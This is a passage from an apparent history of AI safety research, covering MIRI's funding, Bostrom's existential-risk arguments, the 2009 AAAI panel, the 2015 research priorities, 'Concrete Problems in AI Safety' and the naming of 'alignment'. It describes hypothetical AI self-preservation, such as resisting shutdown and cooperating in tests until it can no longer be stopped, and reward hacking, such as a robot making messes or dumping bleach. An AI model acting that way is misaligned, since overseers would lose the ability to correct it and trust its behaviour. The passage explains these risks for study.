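The institute was small. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* has figures from the tax returns for 2010 onward:

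| Year | Total revenue | Donations | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $702,093 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $1,237,556 | $947,787 |

Donations exceeded total revenue in 2014 because the institute lost $129,329 on sales of assets. It took in about $6.3 million over the five years. Until 2012, much of its revenue other than donations came from the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference it had started in 2006 with Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a cofounder of PayPal.

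*SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's returns from 2002 to 2009, is the best guide to the earlier years. The institute ran a surplus in every year except 2008, though it reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009. In 2007 most donations came from Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). The Thiel Foundation has given $1,627,000 in total, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, has given almost exactly as much, some of it more recently. A few wealthy technologists could therefore fund work on the subject for a decade without support from universities or governments.

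### Bostrom's definition and the Oxford institute

In a 2002 paper, "Existential Risks", Bostrom defined the broader category that AI risk falls under. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. The usual definition of the term is based on his, a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

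The last phrase separates Bostrom from the nuclear scientists of the 1950s, who had warned of extinction itself. He divided existential disasters into four classes by what becomes of humanity's potential:

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- In a crunch, people survive but can never develop into posthumans, beings with abilities far beyond ours.
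- In a shriek, a posthuman civilization arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

Taken literally, this means that a healthy, peaceful society that permanently renounced human enhancement would count as an existential disaster, of the type called a crunch. Most people would not call it an existential disaster, and only someone who already accepts transhumanist values has a reason to.

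AI was not yet the leading example of an existential risk. Bostrom ranked bangs roughly by how probable he thought they were, and he put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a simulation that gets shut down. He imagined people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine killing the person who asked by turning the solar system into a giant calculator.

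In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Its first funding came through the university's new James Martin 21st Century School, endowed by Martin, a wealthy writer and consultant on computing. The insurance company Amlin later paid for work on systemic risk, and Open Philanthropy became a major funder after 2014. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. The Singularity Institute had no comparable academic standing, and its connection with the Future of Humanity Institute helped both organizations. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press in 2008, included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky alongside chapters on asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics.

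Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wrote about less distant problems than extinction. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* begins with the near future, using the example of a bank whose mortgage algorithm approves fewer and fewer Black applicants although it never sees anyone's race, perhaps because it infers poverty from their addresses. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted algorithms that people could inspect, and also called for responsibility and resistance to manipulation. The paper then discusses the safety of AI that approaches human intelligence. This paper, at least, treats what became the fairness and existential framings as successive stages of a single subject.

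### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) assembled arguments that he, Yudkowsky and the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had developed over the previous decade. Bostrom had defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, can go with almost any final goal. On this view, a superintelligence would not necessarily choose better goals than ours, and could care only about paperclips.

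The thesis shows only that a dangerous goal is possible. Instrumental convergence is meant to explain why so many goals would be dangerous. Whatever its goal, a machine is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps that goal, becomes more capable and acquires resources. Omohundro had called these tendencies "drives" in 2008. A machine with no hostility toward people would still have a reason to stop them from switching it off and to take materials they need.

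The paperclip example, which Bostrom first used in 2003, combines the two ideas. A superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would turn the Earth into a factory, and would prevent anyone from interfering because interference means fewer paperclips. Setting a limit doesn't help as much as it seems to. The argument assumes that the machine chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility:

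expected utility of an action = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

Suppose the machine's utility is 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. The machine makes a million and counts them. Because its sensors could be faulty, it assigns only a 99.9 percent probability to having made a million, so its expected utility is 0.999. If converting a continent into counting equipment would raise that probability to 99.99 percent, and its expected utility to 0.9999, the machine would convert the continent, because its utility depends only on the paperclips.

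An off switch raises a similar difficulty. Burden describes a result by Nate Soares and colleagues about a machine with a shutdown button. The machine resists being switched off if shutdown has too little utility for it, and behaves badly to make people press the button if shutdown has too much. Making shutdown and continued operation exactly equal in utility gives the machine an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they fail. Bostrom added that good behavior in tests would prove little, because a weak machine would have a reason to cooperate until people could no longer stop it.

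The main objection is that an intelligent machine need not maximize a utility function. Burden observes that humans, the most generally intelligent beings we know of, are often inconsistent and act out of anger or sadness. Today's machine learning systems reduce a numerical error during training, but the finished system doesn't necessarily pursue a numerical goal in the world.

In defense, Omohundro argued that inconsistent agents lose out. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up where it began, so a capable system has a reason to make its preferences consistent. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that consistency alone implies very little, because any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to doing exactly that and 0 to everything else. A machine that answers a question and then stops is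 consistent. The frightening conclusions follow only if the machine's goals concern far-reaching results in the world, and developers might or might not build such a machine. The argument therefore gives a good reason not to build a powerful optimizer with a simple goal, but a much weaker reason to think that every superintelligence would be like that.

*Superintelligence* reached readers far beyond the mailing lists. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Burden suggests that the publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding.

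### Three waves of existential-risk studies

Beard and Torres divide the study of existential risk into three waves, but warn that the waves are not closed groups and did not replace one another. The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Its researchers studied one cause of disaster at a time and looked for a way to block it.

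The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. Effective altruists had no prior commitment to transhumanism. They ranked problems by how important, neglected and tractable they were, which Beard and Torres say is why many of them put AI first. Far more people were already working on climate change and nuclear weapons, so an extra researcher or dollar seemed to achieve more in AI, even to those who did not think AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe. AI's rise from fourth place in Bostrom's list thus partly reflected a judgment that it was neglected, which has to change once money and researchers arrive.

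Researchers in the third wave come from fields such as disaster studies and earth science. Many reject the aim of maximizing future value and doubt that disasters have single causes. Hin-Yan Liu and two colleagues at Copenhagen, for example, distinguish a hazard, such as a volcanic eruption, from the vulnerability that makes it deadly, such as dependence on a few harvests. A small shock can ruin a fragile society. This approach is close to Leveson's analysis of accidents, and it leaves more room for AI dangers that don't involve superintelligence, such as malicious use.

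### What the definition enlarges and what it makes small

Defining harm by its effect on the whole future means counting people who do not exist yet. Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasts another 10 million years. On that figure, lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth five million lives. Bostrom reached a much larger figure by estimating that the local supercluster of galaxies has 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, which makes 10²³ people in a century.

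Compared with such numbers, everything that has happened so far looks minor. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that even the worst wars and epidemics, though tragic for those they struck, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", since they had not changed humanity's long-term fate. A biased mortgage algorithm or a closed factory hardly matters on this scale unless it alters the course of civilization. Bostrom's rule for altruists, "maxipok", was to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. The rule doesn't cover who should bear lesser harms.

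Many philosophers reject the premise that failing to create happy people is a loss comparable to harming people who exist. The calculation also has an internal difficulty, which its supporters call Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises to create an immense amount of happiness if you hand over your wallet. If the promised amount is large enough, even a minute chance that he is honest makes paying the better bet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, and the same doubt applies to tiny reductions in extinction risk. The doubt doesn't apply if the risk is large, because a 10 percent chance of extinction within a lifetime would be an emergency even if only people now alive counted.

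Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and population campaigner whom Beard and Torres discuss, argues that researchers favor "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline. She says they neglect "unsexy" risks that build up slowly, such as soil erosion, freshwater scarcity and mass unemployment. In her view, extinction would be bad because of the suffering of those who die in it, not because of the future they fail to produce. On that view there is no sharp line between existential and lesser catastrophes, and mass unemployment again counts as a danger.

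### The charge of eugenics and the replies

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, and Émile Torres made a more serious charge in "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024). They trace transhumanism, longtermism and five related movements, whose initials form the acronym, to the eugenics of the early twentieth century. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements still aim to produce superior beings and still rank people by intelligence, but have replaced selective breeding with genetic engineering and AI.

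Bostrom's own writing supplied some evidence. His 2002 paper lists among the possible crunches "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might have more children until the species declined. He considered the process too slow to matter. In January 2023 he apologized for a 1996 email to the Extropians list in which he asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He called the email disgusting and wrote that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. Critics found the apology evasive because he left to others the question of whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Oxford investigated and, according to Bostrom, concluded that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere.

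Transhumanists answer that historical eugenicists used state power to decide who could have children, whereas transhumanists want individuals to choose enhancements for themselves. Critics reply that parents choosing under social pressure may reproduce the old ranking even if no official requires it. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh object that the acronym groups people with opposed politics as if they were part of something like a conspiracy.

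Descent from Huxley is also weaker evidence than it seems, because eugenics was widespread among biologists of his time. Hermann Muller, who signed the 1955 Russell–Einstein manifesto against nuclear war, had proposed breeding from the sperm of outstanding men, but this doesn't cast doubt on the danger of hydrogen bombs. The charge is strongest against Bostrom's idea of potential, since somebody has to decide which kinds of people or posthumans would fulfil it. It has little bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off. Torres's own history, written with Beard, describes third-wave researchers who study extinction without being committed to a posthuman future.

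## Three documents by which AI researchers took up safety, 2009–2016

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers considered the intelligence explosion and decided that the public needed reassurance about it. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) includes superintelligence, but alongside unemployment, legal liability and weapons. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda that treats safety as the prevention of accidents in machine learning and mentions superintelligence only to set it aside. By then AI researchers had taken up safety, but they had not simply accepted Bostrom and Yudkowsky's arguments.

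### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI and led it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden. Nearly all were computer scientists, and nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute took part.

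After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The chairs liked the symbolism. But their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), stressed that the biologists had faced urgent decisions during a moratorium on some of their experiments, whereas AI researchers found progress in their own field somewhat disappointing.

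One subgroup looked at fears about the long term. The panel was skeptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Panelists saw value in research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The interim report gives the panel's verdict without its reasoning, so it is unclear whether the panelists doubted that a machine could keep improving itself, which is the weak step in Good's argument, or only thought that it was a long way off.

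A second subgroup discussed nearer-term problems. It wanted AI that protects privacy, explains its reasoning and hands control back to people smoothly, and it worried about computer viruses that could learn about their victims. The third subgroup discussed law and ethics, including liability for a machine's unforeseen behavior, the targeting of weapons, and machines that act as if they have feelings. The interim report does not list unemployment or discrimination among the topics.

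Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the long-running Stanford project of that name to the 2009 panel. Selman, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, recalled that the panelists had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside AI alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

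### The Puerto Rico letter and its priorities

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit whose founders included Tegmark and Tallinn, held a three-day conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, a few months after *Superintelligence* came out. According to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people attended and Tallinn paid for the event. More than 8,600 people signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

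*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out the kind of research that the letter called for. Its priorities reflect the mixture of people who commented on drafts, including Horvitz, Selman, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the weapons scholar Heather Roff, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky about politics.

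The short-term half of the document starts with the economy. It calls for research on which jobs machines will take over and when, on whether the resulting inequality will follow lines of race, class and gender, and on policies such as a basic income. Next come law and ethics. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the document observes, their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits rather than 20,000 thank-you notes. This part also covers autonomous weapons, privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists. Only then does it reach computer science, under four headings:

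- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity means ensuring that a system which meets its specification doesn't also do something unwanted.
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

The difference between verification and validity matters most for the later history. A verified system comes with a proof of this form:

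if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ

Such a proof is no help if the assumptions φ are false, which was Brian Cantwell Smith's point about the Greenland radar. Wiener's worry about purposes applies to the requirements ψ, which may also be wrong. Russell and his coauthors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt repeatedly, so the designers should have asked for a clean floor instead.

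The long-term half applies the same four headings to machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification becomes harder if a machine rewrites itself. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system of sufficient strength can't prove its own consistency, so a machine can't straightforwardly prove that a successor which reasons as it does is trustworthy. Validity includes learning human values by watching what people do, security includes "containers" for machines that might misbehave, and control includes designing a machine that doesn't resist being switched off.

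The long-term half has no headings for economics, law, weapons or privacy. This is odd, because machines that outperform people at most mental work would presumably affect employment more than anything in the short-term list. Wiener had treated unemployment and loss of control as parts of one problem, but the document places unemployment in the near future and loss of control in the distant future.

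To justify work on the distant problems, Russell and colleagues compare it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely. They add that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the AI risks are, whereas insurers can estimate the chance of a fire from past fires. The insurance comparison supports the "modest investment" they ask for, but not putting these risks ahead of all others.

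The document also quotes the AAAI panel in its section on control. The quotation includes the panel's skepticism about an intelligence explosion and its recommendation for more research, but an ellipsis between them omits the panel's skepticism about large-scale loss of control. The quotation also leaves out the advice to reassure the public. These omissions would give a reader the impression of more continuity with 2009 than there was.

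The priorities worked as a boundary object in Wang's sense, since someone worried about lawsuits and someone worried about extinction could both sign the letter. Russell and his coauthors still had to deny that their agenda was "anti-AI". In 2015 the institute also supported separate campaigns on two items from the list, through an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons and another on the digital economy.

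### Where the money went

Soon after the conference, Elon Musk pledged $10 million. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he explains that leading researchers were "saying that AI safety is important". The research priorities mostly referred to robust and beneficial AI, so Musk's term "AI safety", which the institute also used for the program, covered less than the list did.

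Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $105 million. Musk's contribution to the first round was limited to $6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how that funder added $1,186,000 after deciding that good proposals would otherwise fail. The institute announced 37 grants on 1 July. Its annual report puts the total at $7.1 million and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* at $6.5 million, but the amounts in the published list add up to $6,704,830. By title and project summary, they divide as follows:

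| Main topic | Grants | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human values, ethics and control in machines | 12 | $2,109,989 | 31.5% |
| Forecasting and strategy | 5 | $1,793,930 | 26.8% |
| Robustness, validity and explanation | 7 | $1,260,799 | 18.8% |
| Law, liability and professional ethics | 3 | $421,974 | 6.3% |
| Economics, work and finance | 3 | $345,318 | 5.2% |
| Verification | 3 | $337,563 | 5.0% |
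| Training in rationality | 2 | $199,807 | 3.0% |
| Autonomous weapons | 1 | $136,918 | 2.0% |
| Security | 1 | $98,532 | 1.5% |
| Privacy | 0 | $0 | 0% |

Some projects would fit in two rows. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a "Strategic Research Center" run by Oxford and Cambridge, which the institute described as studying policy. Counting it under law and policy instead of forecasting would raise law and policy from 6 to 29 percent and lower forecasting to 4 percent.

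The technical topics (values and control, robustness, verification and security) received 57 percent, as the donor intended. In January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER 2015) announced that most of Musk's money would go to technical AI research and the remainder to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Economics came first in the priorities but received 5 percent. Only 2 percent went to work and the wider economy, through a Stanford study of the transition to an AI economy and a one-day summit on jobs in Washington. The rest of the economics money went to a project on threats to the financial system. None of the project titles mentions discrimination.

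These figures don't show that safety research took money from research on jobs. Musk's donation was new money, and because the rejected proposals are confidential, we can't tell whether few economists applied. Superintelligence also didn't dominate the project grants. At least six of the 32 were mainly about machines at or above the human level, and those six received $752,380, or 16 percent of the project money. If the grant to Bostrom's center is included, the share is about a third of the whole program.

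The program served an existing epistemic community but also drew in established researchers from well beyond it. Five members of the skeptical 2009 panel, including Selman, won grants worth $824,950. Tom Dietterich, by then AAAI's president, received $200,000 for systems that notice when they face something their designers hadn't anticipated. Open Philanthropy also disclosed many personal ties. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former coworker of one of the people deciding on Open Philanthropy's contribution, and five applicants had connections with the Future of Humanity Institute.

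In a later review, Open Philanthropy reported that grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organized or attended 87 workshops. The funder believed the program had made safety research seem more legitimate, but was unsure by how much. In 2015 it had noticed that deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, was somewhat underrepresented. The institute had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 had better chances, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew.

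### Accidents and a cleaning robot

Dario Amodei, a deep learning researcher who was at Google Brain by 2016, had helped assess the applications for Open Philanthropy. In June of that year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposed five problems for researchers working with modern machine learning. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain. The others were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, and John Schulman of OpenAI, a laboratory founded six months earlier. Christiano was working under a $50,000 grant from the 2015 program.

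The paper is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may result from poor design. In an accident, a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. The paper sorts accidents by whether the designer gave the system the wrong objective, had the right objective but could not check the system against it often enough, or trained the system badly. It illustrates all five problems with a fictional robot that cleans offices.

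Negative side effects occur when an objective leaves out things that people care about. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. The designer can add a penalty for vases but can't list everything that might break. A more general approach is to penalize change itself:

reward = reward for the task − λ × d(present state, initial state)

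Here d measures how much the room has changed and λ sets how heavily the change counts. But a robot with this reward would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. A better baseline would be how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box.

Reward hacking means meeting an objective as written while defeating its purpose. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans can make more messes. If the designer measures cleaning by the amount of bleach used, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. An evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, had already done something similar. Its task was to produce a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from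 a nearby computer.

Scalable oversight concerns objectives that take too much time or effort to check often. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but keep a stray phone, and the staff don't have time to judge every object. The paper suggests giving the robot its true reward only occasionally and letting it learn which easily observed signs, such as visible dirt, predict that reward. A robot trained this way should gain nothing by sweeping dirt under the rug, but only if the people doing the occasional inspections check there.

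Safe exploration is a problem for any system that learns by trial and error. A cleaning robot, for example, should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

The last problem is distributional shift, when conditions in use differ from those in training. A robot trained in factories might use harsh cleaning materials in an office or try to wash the office pets with soap. One statistical remedy weights each training example by how often that input occurs in use divided by how often it occurs in training. If a type of room makes up 2 percent of the training examples but 20 percent of the robot's work, each example of it counts ten times. The method assumes that the right response to a given input stays the same in both settings. Amodei and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption, so a system that relies on it may fail without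 warning. They want systems that at least recognize when they are performing badly.

### What the paper placed outside its scope

Near the beginning, Amodei and his coauthors write that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy" but will discuss a different class of problem. A section near the end lists six related topics: keeping sensitive data private, preventing discrimination, defending systems against attackers, preventing people from using AI to do harm, understanding what complicated systems are doing, and responding to economic and social consequences. The paper calls using AI to do harm "abuse," and a footnote distinguishes it from security. Fooling a face recognition system is an attack on its security, while training a program to break into websites is abuse of machine learning.

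"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists these topics under the heading "Related Problems in Safety" and describes research on them as urgent and promising. Elsewhere, it notes that public discussions often use "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk. Discrimination is therefore a safety problem according to the first passage and a related problem outside it according to the second, so later readers could find support for either view.

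| Concern | AAAI panel, 2009 | Puerto Rico priorities, 2015 | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence or loss of control | Unlikely; define it better and reassure the public | Long-term research topic | Set aside as too speculative |
| Unintended behavior | More research on verifying behavior | Verification, validity and control | The main subject, as five problems |
| Jobs and the economy | Not listed | First short-term topic | Related topic, under policy |
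| Legal liability | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Weapons | Listed, under ethics | Listed, under law and ethics | Related topic, under abuse |
| Privacy | Listed | Listed | Related topic |
| Discrimination | Not listed | Only as unequal effects of automation | Related topic, as fairness |
| Attacks and misuse | Listed | Listed, as security | Related topics, as security and abuse |
| Transparency | Listed | No heading of its own | Related topic |

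The range of topics in the table doesn't narrow steadily, since discrimination by algorithms is missing from the two earlier lists but appears in the last, though only as a related issue. The larger change is in priorities. The panel gave most of its attention to familiar social and legal questions, while the 2016 paper treated these as peripheral and focused on a type of failure that the panel had covered in a sentence or two.

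### What the restatement gained and lost

Amodei and colleagues thought that arguing from extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation. They expected their five problems to matter more as AI became more capable, and considered work on them useful against both short-term and long-term risks. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* connects three of the problems to older worries: side effects to Bostrom's paperclips, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to the supervision of a superintelligence.

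The restatement let researchers study the subject through experiments. To study side effects, the paper proposes a simulated room in which an agent has to move a block past vases, and the obstacles change places each time. A student could run this experiment without having an opinion about superintelligence, and a company could use the result in a product.

The field grew. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications and found a significant increase from 2015. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reports that safety workshops had become regular events at the main AI conferences, though the field still had no independent conference. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine learning researchers and found that 68 percent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. It is hard to say how much of this the 2016 paper caused,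 because the increase began before it appeared and Burden credits *Superintelligence* and the deep learning boom with attracting people and money. The term "safety" is also broad enough to suit everyone, and the survey warns that respondents may have meant different things by it.

The original reason for concern dropped out. As late as 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* reported no known technical agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Researchers tended to explain their work by its smaller applications because these were more concrete, and because associations with science fiction put some academics off. *ARCHES* describes the overlap with present-day problems as an advantage, since it makes collaboration easier. But those problems did not cover all of the original concern. A machine's resistance to being switched off, a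 main topic under control in the 2015 priorities, gets only a passing mention in the 2016 document, and research on vases and bleach can succeed completely without solving it.

The restatement also largely left out organizations. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real cases. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Federal investigators nevertheless named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause, because managers could have reviewed recordings of their operators and rarely did. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the autopilot but had come to rely on it too much. A better learning algorithm might have prevented either death, but so might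 closer supervision, which Leveson would have examined. A scheme that sorts accidents by steps in the technical design doesn't cover supervision.

Raji and Dobbe's medical example is less convincing. A cancer hospital in Houston spent $62 million on an IBM system that learned from published guidelines and studies. The system was slow to account for a new drug. Raji and Dobbe treat this as a problem of scalable oversight, but it looks more like distributional shift, which is already on the 2016 list. Amodei and his coauthors had also said that their methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing.

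The objection about intent is harder to answer. If an accident is a departure from what the designer wanted, harm that a company knowingly accepts is not an accident. Raji and Dobbe cite Netflix, which released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations and was sued over privacy. They also point to the badly paid workers who label training data, some of it graphic. These workers can be harmed even when the finished model does what its designers intended.

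## How alignment became the name of a research field

While Amodei and his coauthors were presenting safety as preventing accidents, researchers who worried about superintelligence were looking for a better name for their subject. They had called it "Friendly AI", "the control problem" and "AI safety". Between 2014 and 2018, many of them settled on "alignment". A few years later, AI companies began using the word for the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions.

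### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

In the autumn of 2014 MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, was drafting a technical research agenda. The drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but used "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to someone at the institute who later checked them. MIRI had already used the word in phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before it became a label.

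That November, Stuart Russell replied to an essay on the website Edge about "the myth of AI". His reply, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), urged AI researchers to stop pursuing intelligence alone and to build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He called this the value alignment problem, and thought it would arise even for fairly unintelligent machines that work among people. On 23 December, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The agenda called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

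Participants disagree about who suggested the word "alignment". One person at MIRI remembers Russell proposing it to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. Another participant remembers Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good name for the field. When asked at a later event, Russell said he had not coined the name of the problem. The dates don't settle the question, because Russell's reply and MIRI's change of label fall within a few weeks of each other. Shapiro and Shachter had already used "value alignment" in a little-cited 2002 conference paper.

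MIRI dropped the word "value" because people might mistake one part of the problem for the whole. In Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, learning what to value is one task among several. A machine must also pursue its goals reliably and let its programmers correct their mistakes.

In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky (2015) objected to the other names. He thought "control problem", Bostrom's term, sounded adversarial, as though a rocket were already pointing the wrong way and its builders had to wrestle with it. To him, "AI safety" suggested something added to a finished machine, whereas engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that don't fall down. Yudkowsky revised the page in January 2017, so some of this reasoning may be later than 2015.

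Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", had been discussing "AI control" on a blog of that name. By his own account, he switched to "AI alignment" in 2017, after an email discussion in which Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to "control". Others date his first use of the new term to 2016.

The name spread quickly in 2018. On 9 April Rohin Shah sent the first issue of the Alignment Newsletter to himself and one test reader. A year later it had 889 subscribers (Shah 2019, *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective*). In July the team behind LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about superintelligence, opened a trial version of the Alignment Forum. The forum replaced a site named after "agent foundations", MIRI's mathematical approach. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* explains that agent foundations was only one approach and that the team wanted a wider scope.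 Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, announced the official launch on 29 October and hoped the site would make it easier for newcomers to start technical research. Russell himself had switched to another term by then, and the subtitle of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* uses the phrase "the Problem of Control".

### A polluted river under three definitions

Suppose a factory owner asks an AI system far more capable than any human manager to run the plant and cut costs. The system saves money by piping untreated waste into a river.

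Russell defined an aligned machine as one whose objective matches human values. He described the usual failure mathematically. If a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. For example, a system whose objective depends on the cost of wages, fuel and materials but not on the state of a river will pollute the river as much as it takes to save another dollar. Even if the owner is delighted, the system is misaligned because its objective leaves out the values of the people downstream.

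Christiano's definition involves only the system, A, and its operator, H. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls the system aligned when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but may misunderstand the request. Alignment in this sense is about motives, so an assistant who learns more becomes more useful but not more aligned. If the owner wants a clean river and the system wrongly believes the waste is harmless, the system is aligned but mistaken. If the owner wants the cheapest disposal and doesn't care about the river, a system that does what the owner wants is also aligned.

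Yudkowsky used "alignment" for the whole problem of developing advanced machines "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". That includes the technical work and debates such as how fast a machine's abilities might grow once it passes some threshold. This definition depends on outcomes, so a system that poisons a river counts as a failure whatever it was trying to do.

| What the system does | Russell: do its goals match human values? | Christiano: is it trying to do what the owner wants? | Yudkowsky: is the outcome good? |
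|---|---|---|---|
| Pollutes because it wrongly thinks the waste is harmless | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pollutes because the owner wants cheap disposal and doesn't mind | No | Yes | No |
| Pretends to obey while making itself impossible to switch off | No | No | No |

Christiano later called Yudkowsky's definition "absolutely terrible". He argued that nearly everyone who works on AI believes their work leads to good outcomes, so research on fairness and on making AI more capable would both count as alignment, and people who define a word that broadly can't complain when others stretch it. But Christiano had used a broad definition himself in *AI alignment topics*, a note about funding from 2017 or earlier, which describes alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests".

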